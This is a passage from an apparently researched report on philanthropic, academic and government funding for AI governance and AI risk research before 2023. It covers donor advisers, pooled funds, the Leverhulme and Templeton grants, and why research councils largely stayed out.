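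By the end of 2022 the comparison had reversed. The Schmidts had committed their money for five years, and it went mostly to people with university posts they would keep after the award ended. Schmidt Sciences promised up to $12 million to 25 fellows in 2024. The 28 fellows chosen in 2025 were to share more than $18 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025).

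The programme also moved closer to catastrophic risk, but too late to help researchers looking for money before 2023. Its 2023 fellows included Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whom Schmidt Sciences lists under "Alignment". In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced a separate $10 million for AI safety research.

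## Donor advisers and pooled funds: Longview, Founders Pledge and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Schmidts and Bankman-Fried could afford their own grantmaking staff. Most wealthy donors have none, and someone giving away a million dollars for the first time is unlikely to know who studies AI treaties. They can get free advice from Longview Philanthropy or Founders Pledge, or give to a pooled fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund. Little of the money these three directed before 2023 can be traced to AI governance. The Long-Term Future Fund listed at least $284,551 for AI governance work in two grant reports from 2021, nearly all for one research group. The two advisers probably brought new donors to the field, but their advice was mostly private and their published work was mostly about other risks.

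### How a donor adviser works

A donor adviser finds donors, does the research they don't have time for and helps them give the money. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes its current method, which may be more formal than its early one.

1. **Recruiting a donor.** Advisers meet wealthy people through friends, events and other donors. Longview offers its full service, including teaching and introductions to experts, to people who give more than $1 million a year, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*.
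2. **Researching the options.** Staff look for large, neglected problems on which quick progress is possible, and draw up a long list of projects. For the most promising, they ask what the grant would achieve, why it might fail, what harm it could do, and what would happen without it.
3. **Recommending a grant.** If at least two members of staff think a project is exceptional, Longview sends its donors a written report. This includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its results.
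4. **Moving the money.** If a donor agrees, Longview checks the recipient's legal status and management. The donor then pays from a foundation or a donor-advised fund.
5. **Reporting back.** Staff talk to the recipient regularly, compare the results with their predictions and consider whether to renew the grant.

Donors formally exercise their judgement at the fourth step, but their choice of adviser probably matters more. The adviser's staff discard nearly every other option before they make a recommendation, and a donor can't approve a governance grant that the adviser never proposed. Donors who pay into one of Longview's funds also give up the final decision.

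Longview doesn't charge for its advice, which gives it one less reason to flatter the people it advises, but it still needs the support of whoever pays its salaries. The EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* lists Open Philanthropy and several individuals, such as Justin Rockefeller, among those who now cover its running costs. To limit its funders' influence, Longview doesn't let donors direct or approve its evaluations, and it refuses money from AI companies and their founders, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About*.

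A large funder can gain from paying these salaries. If a $100,000 salary leads other people to give $1 million to projects the funder thinks are good, the funder has done better than if it had given the $100,000 to those projects itself. That works only if the other donors would otherwise have given to something less useful, or not given at all.

### Ben Delo's planned partnership with Open Philanthropy

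Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018 as Effective Giving UK. Its best-documented early client is Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Gunther (2019) reported in *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist* that a childhood friend introduced Delo to MacAskill, who introduced him to Effective Giving. Delo soon met Tuna, Karnofsky and the leaders of the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth.

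By then Delo had supported the Center for Human-Compatible AI, research on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and MacAskill's new foundation for academic work on the long-term future. FF News' *Ben Delo Signs The Giving Pledge* lists several of the same recipients. None was mainly an AI governance group, though the Future of Humanity Institute took part in the pandemic work. Delo also gave £5 million to his old Oxford college for two teaching fellowships, so he did not leave all his giving to advisers.

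That November, Open Philanthropy announced that Delo would initially give it about $5 million a year to grant out. Effective Giving had proposed the arrangement and helped set it up, according to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky 2019). The money would have been new to the field, and equal to about 6% of the $90 million that Todd's estimates imply Open Philanthropy gave to AI and related causes that year. But Open Philanthropy would have chosen the grants, so researchers it had already turned down would have gained little.

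Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan after Delo faced legal charges, and it never received any money from him, according to a later note on Karnofsky's announcement. It had already told a few grantees that Delo was paying for part of their grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna eventually paid for those grants in full.

### Longview's work before 2023

Longview's grantmaking page lists no AI governance grant from before 2023. Its clients could have made some privately, since advisers do not have to publish their recommendations and many donors prefer not to be named. But AI does not seem to have been Longview's strongest subject.

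In May 2022, according to an earlier version of its EA Forum page, Longview worked on reducing existential risk, institutions for future generations, and research on which causes matter most. AI governance could fit under the first two. The page described only one specialised grantmaking programme, a nuclear security programme that Longview had launched in December 2021. Longview was still hiring someone to cover other existential risks.

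The same page put Longview's funding by July 2022 at $15 million from the FTX Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's grant was for two years of Carl Robichaud's work on nuclear security, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. The Future Fund's money was for Longview to grant out, on nuclear weapons policy, research into which causes matter most, and other long-term issues. Some of it could have gone to AI governance, but the Future Fund didn't name AI among the purposes.

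Open Philanthropy also lists a $770,076 grant to Longview for AI policy development at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that has set principles for AI. This would have been a substantial governance grant before 2023, but it appears in the list between awards from 2023, so it was almost certainly made too late to count.

In August 2022, Longview and Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, launched the Longtermism Fund for the general public. Townsend, Sim and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (2022) that it would reduce catastrophic risks and support ideas about protecting the long-term future. It preferred established organisations whose work a newcomer could understand, which made it a cautious alternative to the Long-Term Future Fund.

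One reader of *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* asked whether the fund's managers knew enough about AI, since AI grants can be hard to judge. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can replied in a comment that other organisations with AI expertise, such as Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, would heavily inform those grants. Donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy's judgement would therefore still have relied on it quite a lot.

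The fund raised just over $175,000 from 295 donors in its first few months, or about $600 each. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) announced four grants that December:

- $70,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for research on making AI pursue human aims.
- $60,000 to SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics.
- $30,000 to a team at the research group Rethink Priorities that studied existential risks in general.
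- $15,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, for work on nuclear weapons.

None of them went to a group devoted to AI governance, and the fund didn't pay them until January 2023.

### Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge, based in London, recruits donors before they are rich. An entrepreneur promises to donate a chosen percentage of what they make from selling their company or shares, and Founders Pledge then advises them on where to give it. For example, a founder who owns a fifth of a company and pledges 5% would owe $500,000 if the company sold for $50 million, and nothing if it failed.

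A pledge can therefore take years to produce a grant, or never produce one. By 2024 members had pledged over $10 billion and given more than $950 million, according to Founders Pledge. These totals cover every cause members chose, so they don't show how much went to AI governance.

Founders Pledge published its large report on advanced AI after 2022. *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* is undated, but it dates its author's secondment to the British government to "earlier this year", and the secondment began in 2024. Founders Pledge had already published similar reports on nuclear weapons and biological risks. The AI report recommended FAR AI, which does technical safety research, and three groups closer to policy: the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

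That shows Founders Pledge could guide its members to governance groups once it had researched the subject, but it doesn't show what members funded before 2023. Some may have given to such groups on private advice, or without any advice.

Founders Pledge has also acted as a fiscal host for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank formerly called Alpenglow. A fiscal host is a charity that accepts donations for another organisation and passes them on, usually because the recipient can't easily take charitable gifts itself. In one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later rounds, Tallinn's grant of $1,083,000 to the centre was to be paid to Founders Pledge on the centre's behalf. Founders Pledge's members didn't supply this money, and its researchers didn't choose the recipient. The payment would still appear in its accounts, so adding its income to Tallinn's giving would count the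 grant twice.

Open Philanthropy helped build Founders Pledge with grants totaling almost $7.8 million, more than twice what it had given GovAI by mid-2022. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* records $1.5 million in December 2020, following $5,222,653 in 2018 and an earlier $1,032,947. Open Philanthropy made these grants to strengthen effective altruism, and they funded advice on every subject. Members still decided where their own money went, so Open Philanthropy had much less control over it than it would have had over Delo's money.

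### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

The Long-Term Future Fund is part of EA Funds, a group of pooled funds connected with effective altruism. Researchers apply to the fund, and one of its few managers investigates each serious application. In 2021, the fund replaced fixed application rounds with rolling applications.

In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported 18 grants totaling $982,469, with a median of about $28,000. Many paid for a few months of someone's salary, a course or a research assistant, and the smallest were very small by foundation standards. One applicant who wanted to move into science policy received $1,571 to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy.

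*December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports another 34 grants from the fund, worth $2,081,577. The managers approved 54% of applications, not counting those they rejected immediately. Even allowing for that exclusion, applicants who got past the first look had much better odds than those in the Future Fund's open call, which accepted 4%.

Three grants in the two reports were clearly for AI governance:

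- $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent nonprofit.
- $99,551 for Noemi Dreksler to run surveys on AI governance and forecasting for the same centre over two years.
- $8,000 for an anonymous doctoral student in AI governance whose stipend didn't cover their living costs.

These add up to $284,551, about 9% of the two reports' combined total. The share would rise to 16% if it included a $200,000 grant for a tournament on forecasting existential risks and two small grants to people whose research touched on AI strategy or relations with China. Some grantees chose not to have a public report, so the true figure could be higher.

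The $177,000 grant helped Dafoe's group set up a new organisation after he took a senior job at DeepMind, which meant he could no longer lead a centre inside the University of Oxford. The application was for $257,000, to cover legal costs, pay for the first two employees, and three months of Markus Anderljung's salary while he set up the organisation. Another funder covered $80,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund paid the rest.

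Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, guessed that the group had done most of its good by training people who went on to useful work there and elsewhere. She thought its ties to Oxford had probably attracted people who wouldn't have joined an ordinary nonprofit, and worried that it might lose some of the prestige those ties gave it. But by then the group had a reputation of its own, and some governance researchers were staying at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. She also valued several of the group's reports, including one on China's AI ambitions and one on the failure of an early plan for international control of nuclear weapons.

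Dreksler's surveys were less urgent but would have been hard to fund through a university competition. She planned to ask economists about the effects of AI, repeat an earlier survey of public opinion in several countries, and publish results from a survey of AI researchers. Bergal liked the idea of one person specialising in surveys, because someone who ran them constantly would get faster at it, and other researchers could easily ask for data when a decision depended on it.

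The managers sometimes acted as advisers too. In December they referred two applications, worth $110,000, to private donors because the work might not have qualified as charitable. The fund's totals leave out such grants, so they slightly understate how much money its managers influenced.

### Where the fund's money came from

The Long-Term Future Fund began 2021 expecting to spend $3 million to $8 million, at least twice what it had spent in 2020. EA Funds said that spring that the Long-Term Future Fund had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million to help fill the funding gap. By July it had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

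In the second half of the year, the managers applied to larger institutions and secured two big grants. One was probably the $1.4 million from Tallinn described earlier. With the $675,000, that comes to about $2.1 million, equal to 44% of the total in the fund's three grant reports that year, though much of it arrived too late to pay for those grants. Bergal guessed that donations from smaller donors would no longer be enough and that the fund would depend mainly on large donors.

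McAleese's estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the fund's income is therefore probably too high for grants made before 2022. It may be more accurate for 2022, when the fund was giving more and needed larger donors. The $177,000 awarded to the Centre for the Governance of AI by July 2021 probably came mostly from small donors and Tallinn.

The Long-Term Future Fund depended on a few large donors, which made it less stable after FTX collapsed. In 2023, the fund was unsure of its future income and put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made, according to a comment under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. One applicant complained of hearing nothing for months.

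Open Philanthropy influenced the fund's choice of grants as well as providing part of its income. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund. She stated in the reports that her views weren't her employer's, and that a grant from one shouldn't be taken as support from the other. Even so, she funded the governance centre partly because its work had informed Muehlhauser's thinking. He had already supported the centre in his role at Open Philanthropy, so her decision was not much of an independent check on his.

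### How much of the money was new

The advisers probably brought in more new money than new judgement about what to fund. A technology founder who pledged part of the proceeds from a future sale, or one of the 295 people who paid into Longview's public fund, might otherwise have given nothing to the field. But their gifts may still go to an existing funder's priorities.

Suppose Open Philanthropy would have given a research group $500,000, and a new donor gives the group $70,000. If Open Philanthropy reduces its grant to $430,000, the group is no better off. The $70,000 Open Philanthropy saves goes to whatever it would fund next, which the new donor may never have heard of.

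When Longview's public fund launched, Townsend and colleagues admitted that it would often support projects that would have been funded anyway. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), published after the fund was renamed, found that it often did. Townsend also saw signs that Longview and other funders agreed on how much each would give and shared their private reasoning. That helps avoid gaps and waste, but it also makes a project rejected by one funder more likely to be rejected by the next. Townsend's employer, Giving What We Can, had started the fund and was a project of the same legal entity as Longview. He therefore had reasons to be kind to the fund, which makes his criticism more convincing.

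In 2025, Open Philanthropy named Longview as one of two organisations that advised donors on AI safety independently of it, and welcomed more of them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explained that other funders could correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots. By then Open Philanthropy was paying much more towards Longview's running costs. It had awarded about $4 million in grants dated December 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support*, and roughly $16 million more in October 2024. Longview may well make its own decisions, but the two organisations are hard to call financially separate. Before 2023, Longview received less money from Open Philanthropy and was less involved in AI.

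Extra donors can still help a policy group even if those donors agree with Open Philanthropy about everything. As Coefficient Giving argued in the same article, a group's sources of money affect its influence, because officials and politicians care who is paying. Many groups also want no single donor to supply more than half of their income. For a group at that limit, a dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Open Philanthropy.

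The Centre for the Governance of AI was far from meeting such a standard. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from EA Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own table lists its contribution as $861,000. On either figure, Open Philanthropy had supplied about three-quarters or more of the three funders' total. Other donors would have had to give roughly $2 million more to bring its share down to half, which is about seven times the total of the AI governance grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's two reports.

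## Leverhulme, Templeton and other academic funders that did pay

Some of the money for long-term AI research came from conventional academic sources, though only part of it went to AI governance. James Martin's gift to Oxford, which started the Future of Humanity Institute, came ten years before Open Philanthropy entered the field. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust promised Cambridge up to £10 million (about $15 million) for a new AI centre, about 50% more than Musk had given the Future of Life Institute that January. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) $4.4 million in two grants, the first starting in 2015.

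### The Leverhulme competition

The Leverhulme Trust dates from 1925 and funds research in all subjects. In December 2014 it opened a competition for new research centres, offering each up to £10 million over ten years. *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) says the trust wanted "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" and expected centres to draw on several disciplines. The University of Dundee's *£10m award to establish Leverhulme Centre for Forensic Science at Dundee* says the trust deliberately left the choice of topic to the applicants. The trust therefore did not have to decide in advance that AI deserved a programme.

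Each British university could lead only one bid, so a proposal first had to win an internal competition. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by someone in a university research office, describes one such competition. Academics had six weeks to write three-page outlines. Ten groups did so, and a panel from across the faculties struggled to compare them before it picked one. The trust's guidelines gave little detail, and its staff seemed surprised when the blogger phoned to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant.

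Fundermental also reports that, to be eligible, a centre had to be so new that it had no equivalent anywhere in the world. Most other funders would count the lack of similar centres against a subject, because reviewers would have no track record to judge. Since the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER already existed, the rule may have pushed the Cambridge applicants to propose something broader than either.

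Cambridge won Leverhulme Trust funding for an AI centre, while Dundee won it for forensic science, Liverpool for the design of new materials and Sheffield for climate change. The trust awarded about £110 million in 2015 (Leverhulme Trust, 2016), so the AI centre accounted for up to 9% of the year's total.

### What Cambridge promised

Staff at CSER and at a Cambridge centre for the humanities and social sciences developed the proposal, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The philosopher Huw Price was to direct the new centre, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led the centre's partnership at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

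CSER's executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), described the plan in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, an announcement on the Future of Life Institute's website. Long-term AI safety would be at the centre's core, but its remit would be wider than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, and would include nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The grant would pay for about ten postdoctoral researchers across the partner universities.

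Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important things about the Leverhulme centre was that its ten years of funding would help make the subject a lasting career option for talented people. Few other funders offered support for that long, and the Future of Life Institute's grants ran for three years at most. Karina Vold, who became one of Schmidt Futures' first AI2050 fellows, was a research fellow at the centre from 2017 to 2020.

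*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names the Leverhulme Trust as a funder of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, alongside Open Philanthropy, which gave $5.5 million, and the Future of Life Institute. Because Russell also led the Berkeley branch of the Leverhulme centre, the trust's money was probably part of the same £10 million, and anyone adding up the two centres' funding could easily count it twice.

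### How the centre divided its work

The centre opened in October 2016. Its director, Price, wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a paper for other philosophers, that it had ten projects under way. Some addressed technical questions, such as how to align AI with human values or make its decisions understandable. Others, including those on democracy and on the stories people tell about AI, belonged mainly to the humanities and social sciences.

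The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects* lists ten projects. Two share a description, so the list covers nine subjects, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Projects |
|---|---|
| Policy and politics | Policy and Responsible Innovation; Autonomous Weapons; Politics and Democracy |
| Forecasting | Horizon-Scanning and Road-Mapping |
| Technical safety | The Value Alignment Problem |
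| Philosophy and ethics | Agents and Persons; Augmented Intelligence; The Ethics of Augmentation; Science, Value, and the Future of Intelligence |

A third of the subjects were AI governance in the broad sense. The project on responsible innovation came closest to Dafoe's agenda. It followed up on the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference and studied how researchers, companies and policymakers could build a culture of safety in the industry. The politics project was mostly about accountability and representation, but it also covered what kind of politics could control AI. The largest group was of little use to someone worried mainly about catastrophe. Augmented Intelligence, for example, studied whether digital tools improve human thinking, a question the project traced back to Socrates.

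The centre later organised its work into five programmes. In one, AI: Futures and Responsibility, researchers worked with CSER on how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects and on policies to reduce the risks. Another examined how existing systems affect fairness and democracy. A third included a project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on how fiction and other stories about intelligent machines affect research and regulation, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. That project could matter for governance, since a minister who expects a robot uprising may overlook less dramatic dangers, but it does not directly address problems such as how to verify a treaty.

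The Leverhulme Trust may have paid for about as much research on governing advanced AI as the Future of Life Institute's first two competitions did, though it attracted far less attention from people who tracked the field's funding. Those competitions gave $2.85 million to policy and strategy. If the five programmes had shared the Leverhulme grant equally from the start, the one on long-term risk would have received £2 million over ten years, or about $3 million. The equal split is an assumption, and some of the programme's work was technical.

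The Leverhulme grant did little to reduce the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Even if all of it counted as AI risk funding, £1 million a year would add less than 4% to the $40 million that Todd estimated for AI risk in 2019. The grant was much larger relative to funding for AI strategy alone, which Farquhar estimated at $1.5 million in 2016, about the same as one year of the grant.

### Templeton's two grants to CSER

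The Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the charities that the investor John Templeton founded, first gave CSER a grant of $2,744,668, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018, according to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Price directed this project too, so he led two projects with awards together worth almost $18 million, made within a few months of each other.

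The project was more plainly about catastrophe than the Leverhulme centre. Its summary warns that new technologies could put the power to do catastrophic harm into a few people's hands or, in the case of AI, "take it out of our hands altogether". The researchers planned to start with a rough model of what it takes to study and manage such risks, test parts of it, and revise it based on what worked. They promised practical guidance as well as scientific papers. So an established foundation was openly funding research on human extinction in the year Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant.

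The second grant, worth $1,606,435, ran from December 2019 to November 2022 under the astronomer Martin Rees. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the researchers would forecast global risks and model how one might set off another, then develop policy proposals with the people who would use them. AI was a smaller part of this project. The summary mentions only the malicious use of AI, alongside pandemics and biodiversity loss, and the papers the foundation links to the grant cover climate change, population and the use of AI in farming.

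The two grants totaled $4,351,103, about 15 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CSER from 2019 to 2022. Both projects covered AI as one danger among several, so the share that paid for AI governance is unknown. A quarter would be about $1.1 million, nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave over four years to groups working mainly on AI governance.

The foundation filed both grants under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests that they didn't fit its usual programmes. CSER's researchers had found a funder that allowed exceptions, as they had with the Leverhulme Trust.

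### James Martin's gift to Oxford

Martin made his fortune in information technology and became interested in the future of civilisation. Bostrom met him in the early 2000s. According to Ough, Bostrom then heard from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. Former staff tell a story that Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donor dinner.

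In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift in its history at the time. The gift paid for what is now the Oxford Martin School, which has a small central office and a changing set of research institutes. The school would have £3 million a year, according to IFTF's *Future Now*, and Martin wanted it to work on problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself". Bostrom's institute received a small part of the gift, enough to employ a few people for three years.

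One of those people, Sandberg, later wrote the institute's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He was most surprised that the institute had ever started. He explained that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and the institute began with none of these. Martin could ignore all four criteria because he already believed that this century would be decisive.

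Even with his money, the institute still needed other academic funders. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first big project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union project on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. The staff produced what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared more about. Sandberg quotes a comment from the period that, without enough private donors, the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work as a result.

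AI became one of the institute's main subjects only later. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom could hardly have written a grant proposal for this work in 2005, because nobody had yet planned it. A funder that had insisted on a fixed project would probably have got more research on human enhancement.

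The Oxford Martin School also encouraged work on policy. Its leaders wanted researchers to explain how their findings could change the world and were willing to support outreach to policymakers abroad. One of its programmes, which began in 2011, produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. This AI policy research didn't depend on assumptions about superintelligence, and it led to a separate programme on employment.

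The Oxford Martin School has given two dates for the end of its support for the Future of Humanity Institute. *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that direct funding stopped in 2012, but *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The later date may include money for joint programmes. Either way, the support outlasted its initial three years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures promised the institute up to £13.3 million, so by then it depended heavily on the field's main funder.

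### Why these applications succeeded

An open scheme helped in every case, but it can't fully explain why these funders paid, because the Leverhulme competition was just as open to every other subject.

The applicants had standing that their field lacked. Price held a named chair at Cambridge, Rees was one of Britain's best-known scientists, and Russell had co-written a leading AI textbook. A reviewer who doubted that superintelligence was a proper subject could still see that they had reputations to lose. But most rival bids for a £10 million centre presumably had eminent applicants too, so eminence was probably necessary but not decisive.

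Less conventional donors had also helped make the Leverhulme grant possible. Tallinn had co-founded CSER, where much of the proposal was developed, and had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, whose agenda the new centre adopted. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited Musk's grants with a large part in the field's growth. By the time the trust chose its winners, the field already had institutes, a research agenda and an open letter from leading AI researchers. The trust took a smaller risk than Martin had, and might not have taken one as large as his.

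A broad subject made it easier to bring in several departments and to satisfy reviewers who cared about different things. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence was broader still, with a plan to follow AI's effects on every part of life for a century. Karnofsky's organisation included the study in its 2015 survey of groups working on AI risk. The drawback is that a centre's staff can do everything they promised and still spend very little time on catastrophic risk.

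All of these funders gave through universities, and only a university could lead a bid in the Leverhulme competition. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and AI Impacts, which were independent or part of another nonprofit, could get this funding only as a university's partner.

### Renewals, policy work and delays

In its next round, in 2018, the Leverhulme Trust funded centres on wildfires, demography and biodiversity, Research Professional News reported. This is what one would expect from an open competition. The trust had funded a proposal about AI without making AI a priority, and anyone seeking a second AI centre would have had to show how it differed from the first.

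CSER's second Templeton grant was 41% smaller than the first and started 14 months after the first had ended. A group that relies on such grants has to find other money to pay its staff between them, or let them go. When CSER needed a director for 2023, the Future of Life Institute funded a full five-year post. According to the Institute's *University of Cambridge*, CSER could not have recruited anyone without this funding.

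These funders paid for some contact with governments. The Oxford Martin School supported outreach, and CSER's second Templeton project included policy reports. But the funders treated this as something researchers did alongside their research. None of their awards created an organisation whose main job was to advise officials, whereas Open Philanthropy's funding created one at Georgetown in 2019.

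The money also took a long time to reach researchers. The Leverhulme Trust announced its competition in December 2014 and its winners a year later. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most research posts to start in April 2017, 28 months after the competition was announced. The Future of Life Institute named 37 winners less than six months after Musk's gift. Some of the difference is justified because the trust was funding work meant to last ten years, but the wait would still have frustrated anyone who thought advanced AI might arrive soon.

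University administration could slow down funding even when a donor was ready to pay. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Ough, a donor offered to fund the expansion of a forecasting project there. Much of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, but the university's procedures made that too difficult, and the expansion never happened.

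## Why government research councils largely stayed out

Most academics seeking research funding apply to research councils, public bodies that had far more to give than any donor who cared about transformative AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a budget of about $8 billion a year. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, has about £8 billion, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The NSF division that covers AI spent $194.6 million in 2015, according to AI Impacts, about 200 times Farquhar's estimate of spending across the whole field of AI strategy that year.

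Before 2023 the councils spent tens of millions of dollars on research into AI and society, nearly all of it on problems with systems already in use or soon to be. A proposal on governing transformative AI would have met difficulties at most stages of a council's procedure. The most serious was probably at the start, when the applicant had to find a call for proposals that fit.

### A proposal's route through a council

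Suppose that in 2021 a political scientist at an American university wanted $400,000 over three years to study how countries could check one another's compliance with limits on AI, a question from Dafoe's agenda. One possible funder was NSF's programme on fairness in AI, which Amazon co-funded. The project would have failed four of the requirements in that year's call (NSF 2021). The lead applicant needed expertise in computer science, and the project had to be about fairness, include some advance in computing and have a budget of at least $600,000.

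European Union calls could be just as specific. A 2020 call for proposals on the ethics of new technologies set out much of the work in advance. According to *The ethics of technologies with high socio-economic impact* in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the winners had to identify three or four subjects through horizon scanning and refine guidelines that an earlier project had written. They could have studied AI treaties only as one of those subjects.

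Councils also run schemes that let applicants choose their own topic, but the topic still has to fall within the council's remit, as it does at Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). Verifying an AI treaty requires knowledge of international relations, law and computer chips, which fall to different councils. The applicant would have had to present the project as mainly about one of these and hope that reviewers from that discipline would accept the rest.

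An NSF programme officer then chooses the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Applicants may suggest names, but the officer has to avoid conflicts of interest, which is difficult in a field where most of the specialists have worked together. In 2016, Karnofsky saw little overlap between the people working on AI risk and people with much experience of mainstream AI research. An officer would therefore have had to rely mostly on experts in neighbouring subjects, such as arms control or machine learning.

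Research on peer review suggests that the proposal's novelty would have lowered its score somewhat. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a grant competition at a leading research university that randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so a shortage of specialists may hurt less than expected. An arms control expert might have scored the treaty project higher than a rival in the same small field would have.

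Proposals that mix disciplines also tend to be funded less often. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to an Australian Research Council scheme over five years. The more a proposal combined distant fields, the less likely it was to win funding, even after they allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

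NSF's reviewers judge each proposal on its potential to advance knowledge and its potential to benefit society, and it has to satisfy both criteria. Neither requires quick results, and NSF counts improved national security as a benefit, so the treaty project could have been a respectable candidate. But reviewers also consider, among other things, whether the plan includes a way to assess success and how well qualified the team is. The project would have been weaker on these points, because nobody can test a scheme for inspecting systems that don't exist yet, and a new field has few people with long records. AHRC assesses proposals under similar headings, including the team's ability to deliver.

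Divisive proposals also do worse when funding depends on agreement among reviewers than when one champion is enough. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a one-in-three chance of being enthusiastic. The chance that at least one is enthusiastic, which is often enough for funding in Tallinn's S-process, is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. The chance that at least three are is 21%. The real gap is probably smaller, because NSF's reviewers only advise, and a programme officer who likes an unusual proposal can recommend it despite mixed reviews.

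Overheads were less of a problem in the United States. The Future of Life Institute capped them at 15% and the Future Fund at 10%, while NSF's 2023 call set no special limit, so a university had a good financial reason to prefer NSF. British councils pay only part of a project's cost. In a recent call, AHRC offered 80% of the full economic cost, which includes a share of the university's buildings and administration. On a £500,000 project, the council would pay £400,000 and the university would have to cover the other £100,000. A department might well hesitate to do that for a subject it doesn't regard as its own.

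The last difficulty is how long grants take. NSF tries to tell applicants the result within six months of the deadline, and another office then checks the finances before anyone can spend the money. The 2021 fairness call had a single deadline, so anyone who missed it could not apply that year. This is far slower than the Future Fund's regrantors. But delay alone is a poor explanation for the councils' absence, because hundreds of researchers applied to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 even though it took nearly six months to choose its winners.

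At least one proposal in a closely related area came close to being funded. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) asked the European Research Council, an EU funder of basic research, to pay for "A New Science of Existential Risk". According to CSER, the bid ranked highly but lost in the final round. The high ranking is some evidence that academic reviewers were willing to take the subject seriously. The request was large and its subject fell outside the traditional disciplines, but strong bids on conventional subjects often lose such competitions too. The centre's first grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation later paid for work on much the same dangers.

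### What the councils paid for instead

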